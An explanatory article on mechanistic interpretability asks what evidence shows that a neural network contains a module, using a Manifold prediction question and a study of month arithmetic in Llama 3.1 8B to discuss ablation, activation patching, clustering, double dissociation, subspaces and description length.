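# What Counts as a Module in a Neural Network: Complexity, Task Scope and Demonstrated Use

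## What is being claimed when someone says a network contains a module?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside trained neural networks produce their outputs. These computations come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network's answers are good, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network reaches those answers. They often report that they have found the part that does a particular job, such as adding two numbers. Such a part is a *module*, meaning a separable part of the network that carries out one describable computation which the rest of the network uses.

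A user called vluzko tried to specify in advance what such a finding must show, in a question on Manifold, a site where users bet, mostly with play money, on questions that other users write. The question is *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* LLMs are large language models, the networks behind chatbots. For the question to resolve YES, researchers must extract from an LLM a part that accomplishes an understandable task. vluzko's examples are addition, inference on a decision tree and quicksort, a standard algorithm for sorting a list. The part might be a set of neurons, spread over several layers, that executes the algorithm when run on its own.

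Researchers must find the part and demonstrate that the model uses it "in some interpretable way". If the part implements quicksort, they might alter it to sort backwards, ask the model for sorted data, and check that the data come back in reverse order. This would show that the part sorts, but not that it runs quicksort, since any other sorting method, reversed, would give the same list. The work must cover at least ten modules, or one module together with a proof that no others exist.

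The model must be at least as capable as "OPT-3 66B". No model has that name, but vluzko presumably means the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022, *OPT*) designed the family to roughly match the GPT-3 class of models, which may be where the 3 comes from. Because the threshold is based on capability, a smaller, newer model can meet it. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, an early search for modules in the OPT models, reports some interesting correlations between activations but no strong evidence for or against modules.

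Commenters raised three doubts. One user, jonsimon, expected to find subnetworks that are more active on certain tasks but not cleanly demarcated, because many connections would each contribute a little. The network could not do the task without those connections, but a "module" that included them all would be most of the network. vluzko replied that this would most likely resolve NO, depending on how tangled things were. The other two doubts, in a follow-up comment, were whether a module counts if it appears only in a learned basis and not among individual neurons, and whether date arithmetic ("today is January 19th, in exactly 2 weeks it will be") is complex enough. vluzko answered neither. The criteria could be refined until 2026, but a copy of the Manifold page stored in October 2025 has no marked changes.

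*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an "addition module" in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. According to Goodfire, when asked which month is six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

### The parts of a language model

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the technical paper behind that announcement, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama answered 82% of them correctly for offsets of up to twelve months. The prompt "six months after August" is enough to introduce all the machinery.

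Llama is a *transformer*, the standard design for language models. It first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream* at that position. At the start, the list at "August" encodes little more than the word itself. The model then passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, each of which contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP. Every component takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back to it (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). Because these results accumulate, a component in an early layer can directly affect one many layers later.

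An *attention head* moves information between positions. The model has to produce its answer at the last token of the prompt, so heads must bring to that position the fact that the month is August and the fact that the offset is six. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and combines what is already there. It consists of thousands of *neurons*. In Llama each neuron has three fixed lists of weights, *g*, *u* and *d*. When the residual stream holds the list *h*, the neuron computes one number,

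*a* = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*),

and adds *a* times *d* to the stream. (SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero.) The multiplication is useful for sums, because one factor can depend on the month and the other on the offset. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. If all has gone well, "February" scores highest.

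An *activation* is any of these intermediate numbers during a run: the value *a* of a neuron, the output of a head, or the residual stream itself. Unlike weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

A large language model has many components that could form a module. OPT 66B has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 heads in total, and the model table in *μ-MoE* (2025) lists 36,864 MLP neurons per layer, or about 2.4 million in total. A module can also be a set of directions in a layer's activations. These activations form a single vector, which researchers can describe along any set of directions they choose, called a *basis*. Single neurons are one basis. Another comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The commenter on Manifold was referring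 to this kind of basis with the phrase "learned basis". Some chosen directions together span a *subspace*, which may involve many neurons. A part that is compact in one basis may therefore be spread across thousands of elements in another.

### Removing a part and swapping it

To find out what a part does, researchers interfere with it during a run and watch the output. A blunt way to do this is *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and measuring what changes. For "six months after August", a researcher might set the activations of some neurons in the layer 18 MLP to zero at the last token, let the remaining layers run as usual, and check how the score for "February" changes. Feucht and colleagues did this with just two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even. Probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours,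 which for February are January and March.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, with no special meaning in the network. They consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled. Averaging the activations over many questions about months would presumably keep what the questions share, such as that the answer is a month, and lose what distinguishes August from May.

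Either way, ablation removes everything that a component carries. The same activations might encode that the text is in English, that the question is about months, and that the sum is 14. If removing them ruins the answer, the researcher does not know which of these losses did it. *Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe goes like this for the running prompt:

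1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "two months after August", to which the answer is October.
2. Run the model on this second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on "six months after August", but at one chosen place, for instance the output of the layer-18 MLP at the last token, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the scores for "February" and "October" with those of an undisturbed run.
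5. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

If the answer moves towards October, the patched place carries something that depends on the offset. The experiment does not test for anything the two prompts share, including the starting month. To trace the starting month, the researcher would patch from "six months after May".

Patching a subspace allows a sharper test. Suppose a researcher believes certain directions at the last token encode the starting month and nothing else. They patch only those directions from "two months after October" into "six months after August". If they are right, the model should now answer "April", six months after October, although the correct answers to the two prompts are December and February. A patch that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer repeatedly. Feucht and colleagues scored swaps of this kind by *interchange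 intervention accuracy*, the share of patching experiments in which the model gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts.

It also matters which run supplies the activations and which receives them. If only the offset from "six months after August" is copied into the "two months after May" run, the model should answer "November", because "February" needs both the six and the August. In the opposite direction, corrupting either one in the "six months after August" run is enough to lose "February". Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate. Copying good activations into a bad run (denoising) misses inputs that only work together, while copying bad activations into a good run (noising) finds each of them. When either of two parts can do the job alone, denoising finds each one, but noising one may show little because the other can still do the job.

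Researchers commonly say that noising tests *necessity* (the behaviour fails when the component is removed) and that denoising tests *sufficiency* (the behaviour survives when everything outside the component is removed or replaced). The match between denoising and sufficiency is loose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active, but its test is a patch into a corrupted run, where the rest of the network is still working. For example, copying the whole residual stream at the last token, just before the final scores, from "six months after August" into any other prompt will make the model answer "February". The earlier layers have already worked out the answer by that point, so the patch shows where the answer is but not what computed it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*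 (2026) adds that an effect from patching shows neither that the part is necessary nor that it is the only route to the behaviour.

### Boundary, complexity, task scope and use

Someone who says that Llama contains a module for date arithmetic is making claims about four things. The *boundary* is which components or directions belong to the module, and whether they can be separated from the rest of the network. *Complexity* is whether the computation is substantial enough to be called a module. *Task scope* is the stated range of inputs, formats and operations over which the module is supposed to work. *Use* is whether the model relies on the module in a way that an observer can predict. vluzko's criteria are fairly explicit about boundary and use. They address complexity only through examples, and quicksort is a good deal more complex than addition. They omit task scope, so a part that adds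 single digits and one that adds numbers of any length might both count as "addition".

Evidence on one of these points is not evidence on the others. Li and Subramani looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, where a *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, removing a task's circuit usually hurt that task more than removing a random set of components of the same size and type, which is evidence that the model uses the circuit for that task. But removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much damage. The difference in accuracy averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. These components matter to the task, but they don't form separate mechanisms for, say, addition and answering science questions.

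A part can also have a clear boundary but do very little. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. A single head has about as clear a boundary as any part of a transformer. For the months of the year, however, a twelve-entry lookup table would do the same work, so a critic could reasonably say that nobody has found an algorithm.

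Llama's adder illustrates the question of task scope. Feucht and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses it to add forward offsets to months, weekdays and hours. They did not study backward offsets ("four months before July") or the distance between two dates, and they did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February. It is fair to call the adder "a module that adds", but calling it "a module for date arithmetic" on the same evidence of use would go well beyond what they tested.

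Some structures are easy to find in a model, but the model does not seem to use them for the task in question. Llama represents the months as a circle, and Feucht and colleagues could recover this circle at the token "August" in layer after layer. But the model does not seem to answer "six months after August" by going halfway round the circle. The month and the offset come together at the last token at layer 18, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25, when the model had already computed the sum. They searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so they might have missed a fainter circle.

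## What separates a module from the rest of the network?

Any part of a network needs some connections to the rest to be of use to it, so a boundary is a matter of degree. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) worked out what this means for complex systems in general. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days it is nearly even throughout the building.

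Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each room's temperature is almost independent of the others over short periods and depends only on their overall temperatures over long ones, so one thermometer per room is enough. A transformer has no obvious counterpart to hours and days, but the idea that a summary of each subsystem is enough still applies. If Llama has an adder, the later layers should need only its result, 14, and not the individual activations that produced it.

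The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the word "module" in the study of the mind in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a mental module. A system must have most of them to an appreciable degree to count as one. One mark is *domain specificity*, which is close to task scope and means that the system deals with a restricted subject matter, such as faces. Another, which Fodor thought more or less essential, is *informational encapsulation*, which means that the system cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its inputs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after you have measured them.

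Changing the topic of the prompt would test whether Llama's adder is encapsulated. An encapsulated adder would take in only the month and the offset, so it should compute 14 whether the prompt is about a birthday or a tax deadline.

### Strong connections inside, weak connections outside

The most literal way to apply Simon's idea to a neural network is to look only at its weights. For Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, a module is a set of neurons with strong internal and weak external connections. They treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins every two connected neurons in neighbouring layers. The strength of the line is the size of the weight between them, ignoring its sign. They score a division of the neurons into groups *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ by its *normalised cut*:

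n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that lead out of a group. vol(*X*ᵢ) is the sum, over all neurons in the group, of the strengths of each neuron's connections. Each fraction is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside, and a low sum of these fractions means the groups are well separated.

Suppose a network has neurons *p* and *q* in one layer and *r* and *s* in the next. The connections *p*–*r* and *q*–*s* have strength 0.9, and *p*–*s* and *q*–*r* have strength 0.1. If *p* is grouped with *r* and *q* with *s*, each group has a volume of 2.0, because the connections at each neuron add up to 1.0. The connections between the groups have a total strength of 0.2. Dividing this by each group's volume gives 0.1 per group, so the n-cut is 0.2. Pairing *p* with *s* and *q* with *r* would give 1.8. Grouping the neurons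 by layer would give 2, the worst possible score for two groups, because neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other.

Filan and colleagues trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruned 90% of the weights. They then used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into four groups with a low n-cut. For comparison, they made 320 scrambled copies of each network by shuffling the weights within each layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, all ten trained networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their copies. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven did. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one did, and five had a higher n-cut than all their copies.

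The effect is small even where it is reliable. The Fashion-MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 1.88, against 1.99 for the shuffled copies. With four groups, this means that on average about 47% of a group's connection strength led outside it, compared with 50% after shuffling. Filan and colleagues described the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A replacement paper, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), divided networks into 12 groups and compared them with 50 shuffled copies.

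One of the 2020 experiments makes it hard to interpret these clusters as modules. The team trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Those that managed it were about as clustered as networks trained on images of clothing. Random labels contain no subtasks, so the clusters can hardly have corresponded to any. The graph also leaves out the *biases*, the constants added to each neuron's input, so a neuron whose bias keeps it switched off on every input still counts in full. In a transformer, what to count as a connection is less clear, because components communicate through the shared residual stream.

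Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether separate wiring leads to separate functions. They built a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself over several steps, from two halves of 100 neurons each, with every neuron connected to every other in its half. Each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each half needed only one bit from the other, whether the other's digit was odd or even, so the task gave the halves every opportunity to specialise.

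Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of the possible connections between the halves that actually existed. For this design a standard measure of structural modularity works out as

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*),

which runs from 0 when everything connects to everything up to ½ when the halves have no connections between them. They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout on each half to see which digit it could name, they checked whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed, and they counted which half contained the weights needed to recognise each digit.

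The readout and activity measures of specialisation began to rise only above a *Q* of 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves existed. The measure based on counting weights rose substantially from about 0.4. At a *Q* of 0.35, with about 18% of the possible connections, the wiring diagram would have shown two obvious clusters, yet there could be little or no specialisation. The experiment shows that a visible boundary in the wiring can have almost no functional meaning, though the exact thresholds come from one small network and one artificial task and probably don't transfer to other networks.

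Neurons that respond to the same inputs do not necessarily affect the output in the same way, so grouping neurons by what they do can give different modules depending on which of the two is compared. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the neurons of simple networks using several methods, some based on responses to inputs and others on effects on the output. Methods of the same kind usually agreed about the groups, but there was little agreement between the two kinds.

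### Finding the weights that do a job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, start from a function, such as addition, and look for the weights responsible for it. They take a trained network and freeze its weights. Then they give each weight an on/off switch and train the switches, using only examples of the chosen function. This training penalises wrong answers, but it also penalises leaving switches on, so weights that the function does not need tend to go off. The final pattern of switches is a *weight mask*, and the weights that remain on are the proposed module. The switches have to be all-or-nothing. If training could turn weights up and down, it might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. (Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, also works on weights but splits them into simpler pieces.)

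Csordás and colleagues used the masks to look for two properties. *Specialisation* means the network uses different weights for different functions. *Reuse* means it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function.

To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When they applied the addition mask to an ordinary feedforward network and gave it multiplication problems, it tended to add the numbers. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, produced invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. Overall, the networks specialised to some extent.

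To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues gave networks four numbers and asked for both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. The networks learned a separate adder for each sum, where a programmer would write one and call it twice. When the researchers removed the weights that the LSTM needed for *a* + *b*, it got 2% of those sums right, which is about as good as guessing, and 100% of the *c* + *d* sums. When they removed the weights for *c* + *d* instead, it got 99% of the *a* + *b* sums right and 2% of the *c* + *d* sums. The separation was less clear in the feedforward network, which still got 20% of the *a* + *b* sums right without the weights for *a* + *b*, and 94% of the *c* + *d* sums.

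The same lack of sharing appeared on a harder task, a collection of mathematics problems. Masks trained on easy examples lost accuracy on hard ones, although the same rules govern both. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult to learn because the same weights have to carry data to a shared module and also transform it. Reuse might be easier for transformers to learn, since they have attention heads to move information. Llama, a transformer, does seem to use one adder for months, weekdays and hours.

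A mask can isolate weights that perform a function even if the intact network does not use those weights to perform it. Béna and Goodman point out that masking can produce good subnetworks even from an untrained network with random weights, although their own masks worked substantially better on trained networks. For the two adders, the effects of removing the weights are therefore more convincing evidence.

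### Double dissociation

The two adders show a *double dissociation*, in which removing part A harms task A and spares task B, while removing part B does the reverse. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. Some people with brain injuries can no longer recognise faces but keep their other abilities, which is part of the evidence for a separate face-recognition system.

One such loss is not enough to show that a part belongs to a particular task. If removing part of a network ruins multiplication but spares addition, the part might belong to multiplication, or multiplication might be more fragile. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition in the networks above, so random damage would presumably hit it more often. If removing a different part ruins addition but spares multiplication, fragility can't explain both results.

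Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, provide a good worked case. They trained ten recurrent networks of 256 neurons on noisy signals about motion and colour, with a cue that told the network which of the two to report. They then removed the part that they had identified with each judgement. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
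|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |

Each question has two possible answers, so without the motion part the networks were practically guessing about motion. To summarise such results, Saha and colleagues use a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

The intended loss, Δˢᵉˡ, is the accuracy lost on the task that a removal should harm, and the collateral loss, Δᶜᵒˡ, is the accuracy lost on the task that it should spare. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger collateral loss, or zero if the difference is negative. In the table, the intended losses are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the collateral losses are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

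In principle the index can approach 1, but in this experiment a fall from 87% accuracy to guessing would give only 0.37. The measured value of 0.278 is about three quarters of that. Because the value that guessing would give depends on the task, index values from different tasks are not directly comparable.

### Does a module have to consist of neurons?

The motion and colour parts in the table were not groups of neurons. When Saha and colleagues tried to divide these networks neuron by neuron, the index stayed near zero.

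As a toy example, suppose a layer has two neurons that carry two numbers, *m* for motion and *c* for colour. One neuron's activation is *m* + *c* and the other's is *m* − *c*. If *m* is 3 and *c* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Later layers can recover *m* as half the sum of the activations and *c* as half their difference. Ablating the first neuron changes the activations to 0 and 2, so later layers calculate *m* as 1 and *c* as −1, and both are wrong. Removing the *direction* that carries *m* instead leaves activations of 1 and −1. Later layers then calculate *m* as 0 and *c* as 1, so only the motion information is lost. Neither neuron specialises in motion or colour, but the two quantities are separate in another basis.

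Researchers often look for a better basis with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activation vector *h* into a long list of numbers *f*, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* by adding up learned directions, each multiplied by its number in *f*. In a common version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. The list is usually longer than the vector, because a network may pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons (*superposition*). One learned direction might be active only when the text mentions a month.

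Researchers may be able to use such a direction to learn what the network represents at that point, but it is not yet a module. This training doesn't take into account any task or how the network later uses the direction. The copy is also imperfect, and the computation may depend on what it leaves out.

Saha and colleagues start instead from two tasks and ask whether the activations already contain a separate subspace for each. They multiply the activation vector *h* by a matrix *Q* (no relation to the *Q* above) and split the result into three blocks, one for task A, one for task B and a residual for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix:

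- A *permutation* only reorders the entries, so each part has to be a group of neurons.
- An *orthogonal* map also allows rotations. Each part can be any set of directions, but the directions for A must be perpendicular to those for B.
- An *invertible* map may stretch and shear as well, within a set limit, so the directions for A and B can be at an oblique angle.

The three kinds of map are nested, since every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal map is invertible. If two tasks can be separated only by an invertible map that isn't orthogonal, the network uses neither separate neurons nor orthogonal subspaces for them.

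For the recurrent networks, they trained *Q* together with two simple readouts, so that block A alone contained enough information to answer task A and block B enough to answer task B. Then they ran the network on new trials, and at every time step they applied *Q*, set one block to zero, converted the result back into ordinary activations, and let the network continue. This tested whether the zeroed block was necessary, whereas training had rewarded sufficiency. The test was not entirely independent of training, because during training they kept whichever version of *Q* did best on a rough stand-in for the index.

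Their main results come from networks that had each learned eleven tasks. In one task the network has to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in another it has to say which of two stimuli is stronger. These two have no computation in common. Some networks used *softplus* neurons, whose output is always positive, and others used *tanh* neurons, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks were not modular, because most of their neurons took part in both tasks. The index came out as follows:

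| How the parts were defined | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Saha and colleagues obtained the figures in the first row by assigning neurons to tasks according to how much each neuron's activity varied in each task. Training a permutation to find better groups raised the tanh result only to 0.08. The fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus column must come from imperfect training, since the wider search includes every rotation.

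A sceptic might say that a flexible enough map can split anything. Saha and colleagues checked this in the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26 there. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. So the linear maps were picking up something that was already in the network. (Non-linear maps are another matter, as they can fit almost any algorithm.)

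They also tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli and comparing them after a delay. The index never rose above about 0.05, and they call these pairs non-modular. That conclusion is too strong, because double dissociations become rarer as a network reuses its modules more. A network could have a perfectly separate comparison module, which both tasks use, and a separate memory module for the delay. Removing the comparison module would ruin both tasks, so the collateral loss would equal the intended loss and the index would be zero.

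The same thing would happen with Llama's adder if researchers compared months with weekdays. A fairer comparison would use a task that needs no addition, such as naming the month of a holiday. But a shared part doesn't explain every failure to find separate circuits, since Li and Subramani's circuits were not separate even for tasks as different as addition and science questions.

The evidence on language models is weaker. The experiment did not ablate anything in a running language model, although according to the abstract, syntax and semantics "dissociate under subspace ablation". For each of three models, the largest being the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, Saha and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence. They trained *Q* to place paraphrases close together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template close together in the other. They then tested retrieval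 on 627 new sentences, checking, for example, whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the semantic subspace included its paraphrase or only some of the 70 sentences that shared its grammar.

In GPT-2 XL, the syntactic subspace was no better than the semantic one at finding the grammatical match when both consisted of neurons. After a general linear map, the semantic subspace found the match only about 5% as often as the syntactic one. So grammar and meaning are largely encoded in different directions. But nobody removed the syntactic subspace and checked whether the model lost its grammar while still handling meaning. Saha and colleagues mention such behavioural tests as a natural next step.

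One of their own results shows why retrieval is not enough. For each signal in the motion and colour networks, they found the single direction that best predicted it. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in the signals, but removing the directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

A module does not have to consist of neurons, but it must include the weights that perform its computation. Csordás and colleagues describe neurons as mere "wires" that transmit information, while the weights do the actual computation. The same applies to directions, so a subspace by itself is not a module. Someone who finds the subspace that carries the month must also identify the weights that read from it and those that write the result before claiming to have found a module.

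### How much of the network would a complete module include?

The experiments above give some support, but not much, to jonsimon's objection on Manifold that a complete module would be most of the network.

In Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, the index stopped rising once each subspace had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions, or 6% to 8%. When they removed the residual, everything outside the two subspaces, accuracy fell from 87% to 72% on both tasks, about 40% of the way to guessing. They conclude that the residual contains or supports shared or redundant information. The small subspaces explain why motion and colour can be separated, but a complete account of either task would have to include something from the remaining dimensions, which make up most of the layer.

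Some of what a task needs is infrastructure. To add six to August, Llama must also read the prompt and turn its final activations into a word. If a module includes everything the answer depends on, the objection is trivially true, just as a calculator's adding circuit would have to include the battery. Csordás and colleagues found most of the sharing between addition and multiplication in the first and last layers, where one would expect the infrastructure to be. A sensible way to exclude infrastructure is to fix the module's inputs and outputs in advance and leave out anything that unrelated tasks also need.

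Plotting accuracy against the share of components kept would settle the remaining question. Researchers would rank the components by their contribution to the task on one set of questions. Then, on a fresh set, they would keep the top 0.1%, 1%, 10% and so on, replace the activations of all the others with averages, and measure accuracy each time.

If Llama still answered 78% of the month questions correctly with 1% of the neurons in the relevant layers, and its full 82% with 5%, the objection would fail for this task. If accuracy were instead 10% with 1% of the neurons and 25% with 10%, and reached 80% only when most of the neurons were restored, jonsimon would be right, and by vluzko's reply the Manifold question would probably resolve NO. Accuracy might also rise steeply to 60% and then more slowly, which would indicate that a small group of neurons contributes most of the accuracy and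 many others add a little each. vluzko's criteria don't include a threshold for how much of the performance a part must recover, so someone would have to choose one.

Two more curves would guard against mistakes. The first shows accuracy on an unrelated task with the same components kept. If it rises just as fast, the ranking has found generally useful components rather than a module. The second shows the effect of removing the top components and keeping the rest. This matters because averaging nearly everything in a network can push it into states it never reaches in normal use, so a poor score with 1% kept may only reflect the disruption. If removing that 1% destroys the ability and little else, there is still a good case for a module.

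The shape of the curve also depends on the basis. A tanh network might give a gradual curve when researchers count neurons and a steep one when they count directions. Both would be accurate, because a single direction can involve every neuron in the layer. The number of directions is the relevant count for altering one computation while leaving the others alone. But if someone wants to cut the module out and run it on its own, as vluzko's example of a set of neurons suggests, a module with few directions could still require nearly every neuron in the layer. A claim about a small group of neurons, such as the 28 addition neurons in Llama, has to hold when researchers count neurons, which is the stricter test.

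## How complex must the computation be?

A group of neurons can be easy to separate from the rest of a network and still store only a list of answers. Llama could in principle answer "six months after August" by looking up the pair (August, 6) among 144 stored sums. Ablating the list would ruin the answers, and patching in a different month would change them as predicted, just as with a real adder. vluzko's criteria don't include a way to tell a lookup from an algorithm, so a general test would help.

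### Tables and rules

One measure of complexity is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a function or an explanation in a fixed language. A table of answers can represent any function with finitely many inputs. Sometimes a much shorter rule generates the same table, which gives a network an algorithm to learn. On this view, a task's complexity is the difference in length between the table and the shortest rule.

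There are 7 × 7 = 49 sums of a weekday and an offset of one to seven days. Each answer is one of seven days, which takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits to specify, so a table of all the answers needs about 138 bits. For months, there are 144 sums at log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits each, or about 516 bits. Combining every date in a 365-day year with every offset from one to 365 days gives 133,225 sums at 8.51 bits each, or about 1.1 million bits.

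The rules grow much more slowly. With weekdays numbered from 0 to 6, the Python expression (a+b)%7 gives the answer, where % takes the remainder after division. Its seven characters take 56 bits at eight bits each. Months need (a+b)%12, which takes 64 bits. For full dates, a program can add the offset to the day of the month, then, while the result exceeds the month's length, subtract that length and move to the next month. The only new facts it needs are the month lengths, which can be stored in two bits each because every month of an ordinary year has 28, 30 or 31 days. The program fits into about 100 characters, or 800 bits, which is more than a thousand times shorter than the corresponding table.

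The same calculation puts other tasks in order:

| Task | Number of questions | Size of the table in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A stored fact, such as which of 1,000 cities has the Eiffel Tower | 1 | 10 |
| The next month | 12 | 43 |
| Weekday plus offset | 49 | 138 |
| Month plus offset | 144 | 516 |
| Sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| Date plus offset | 133,225 | 1.1 million |
| Sorting ten different items | 3.6 million | 79 million |
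| Search: does any route join two given points in a network of ten? | 35 trillion | 35 trillion |

A stored fact has no rule behind it. There is a rule for finding the next month, but writing it in Python as (a+1)%12 takes 64 bits, while a table of the answers takes only 43. By this measure, a critic who says that a successor head has merely learned a list is right, at least if the head handles only months. A head that uses one method for months, weekdays and numbers would be harder to dismiss. For adding weekdays, the rule is shorter than the table, but only slightly.

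Sorting and search also differ from the additions because they take more steps as the problem gets larger. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can presumably sort lists only up to some length.

The gap in length between the table and the rule depends as much on the range of questions as on the rule. Plain addition has a simpler rule than month addition, because its sums don't wrap round, yet its table is about 150 times as long. Going from two-digit to three-digit numbers would widen the gap again without making the rule more complex. A large gap therefore shows that a table would be a wasteful explanation, but not that the rule is complex.

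It also doesn't show that a network couldn't hold the table. At 16 bits per weight, the month table would fit into 33 of Llama's eight billion weights. Even if training could store only two bits in each weight, the full date table would take up less than 0.01% of the model. The better reason to doubt a table is that the model would have to learn every entry separately from its training text, whereas a rule also covers dates and offsets that never appeared together in that text.

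Description length also depends on the language used. (a+b)%7 is short because Python has a built-in remainder operator, and counting the Python interpreter as well would bring the total to millions of bits. Switching languages can change the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. That amount is negligible compared with a table of a million bits, but it can be far larger than a table of 138 bits.

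The second limit is that no program can find the shortest description in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first table that has no description under a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the table far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Any rule that someone finds still sets an upper limit on the shortest description, so the true gap is at least as large as the calculated one. But there is no general way to prove that a table has no rule behind it.

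### A recovered algorithm

Researchers first reconstructed an arithmetic algorithm from networks far smaller than Llama. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied one-layer transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, credit them with the explanation now known as the *Clock* algorithm.

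In the Clock, the network represents a number *a* as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It does the same for *b*. It then multiplies coordinates to find the point for the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by how close that answer's point is to the result. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

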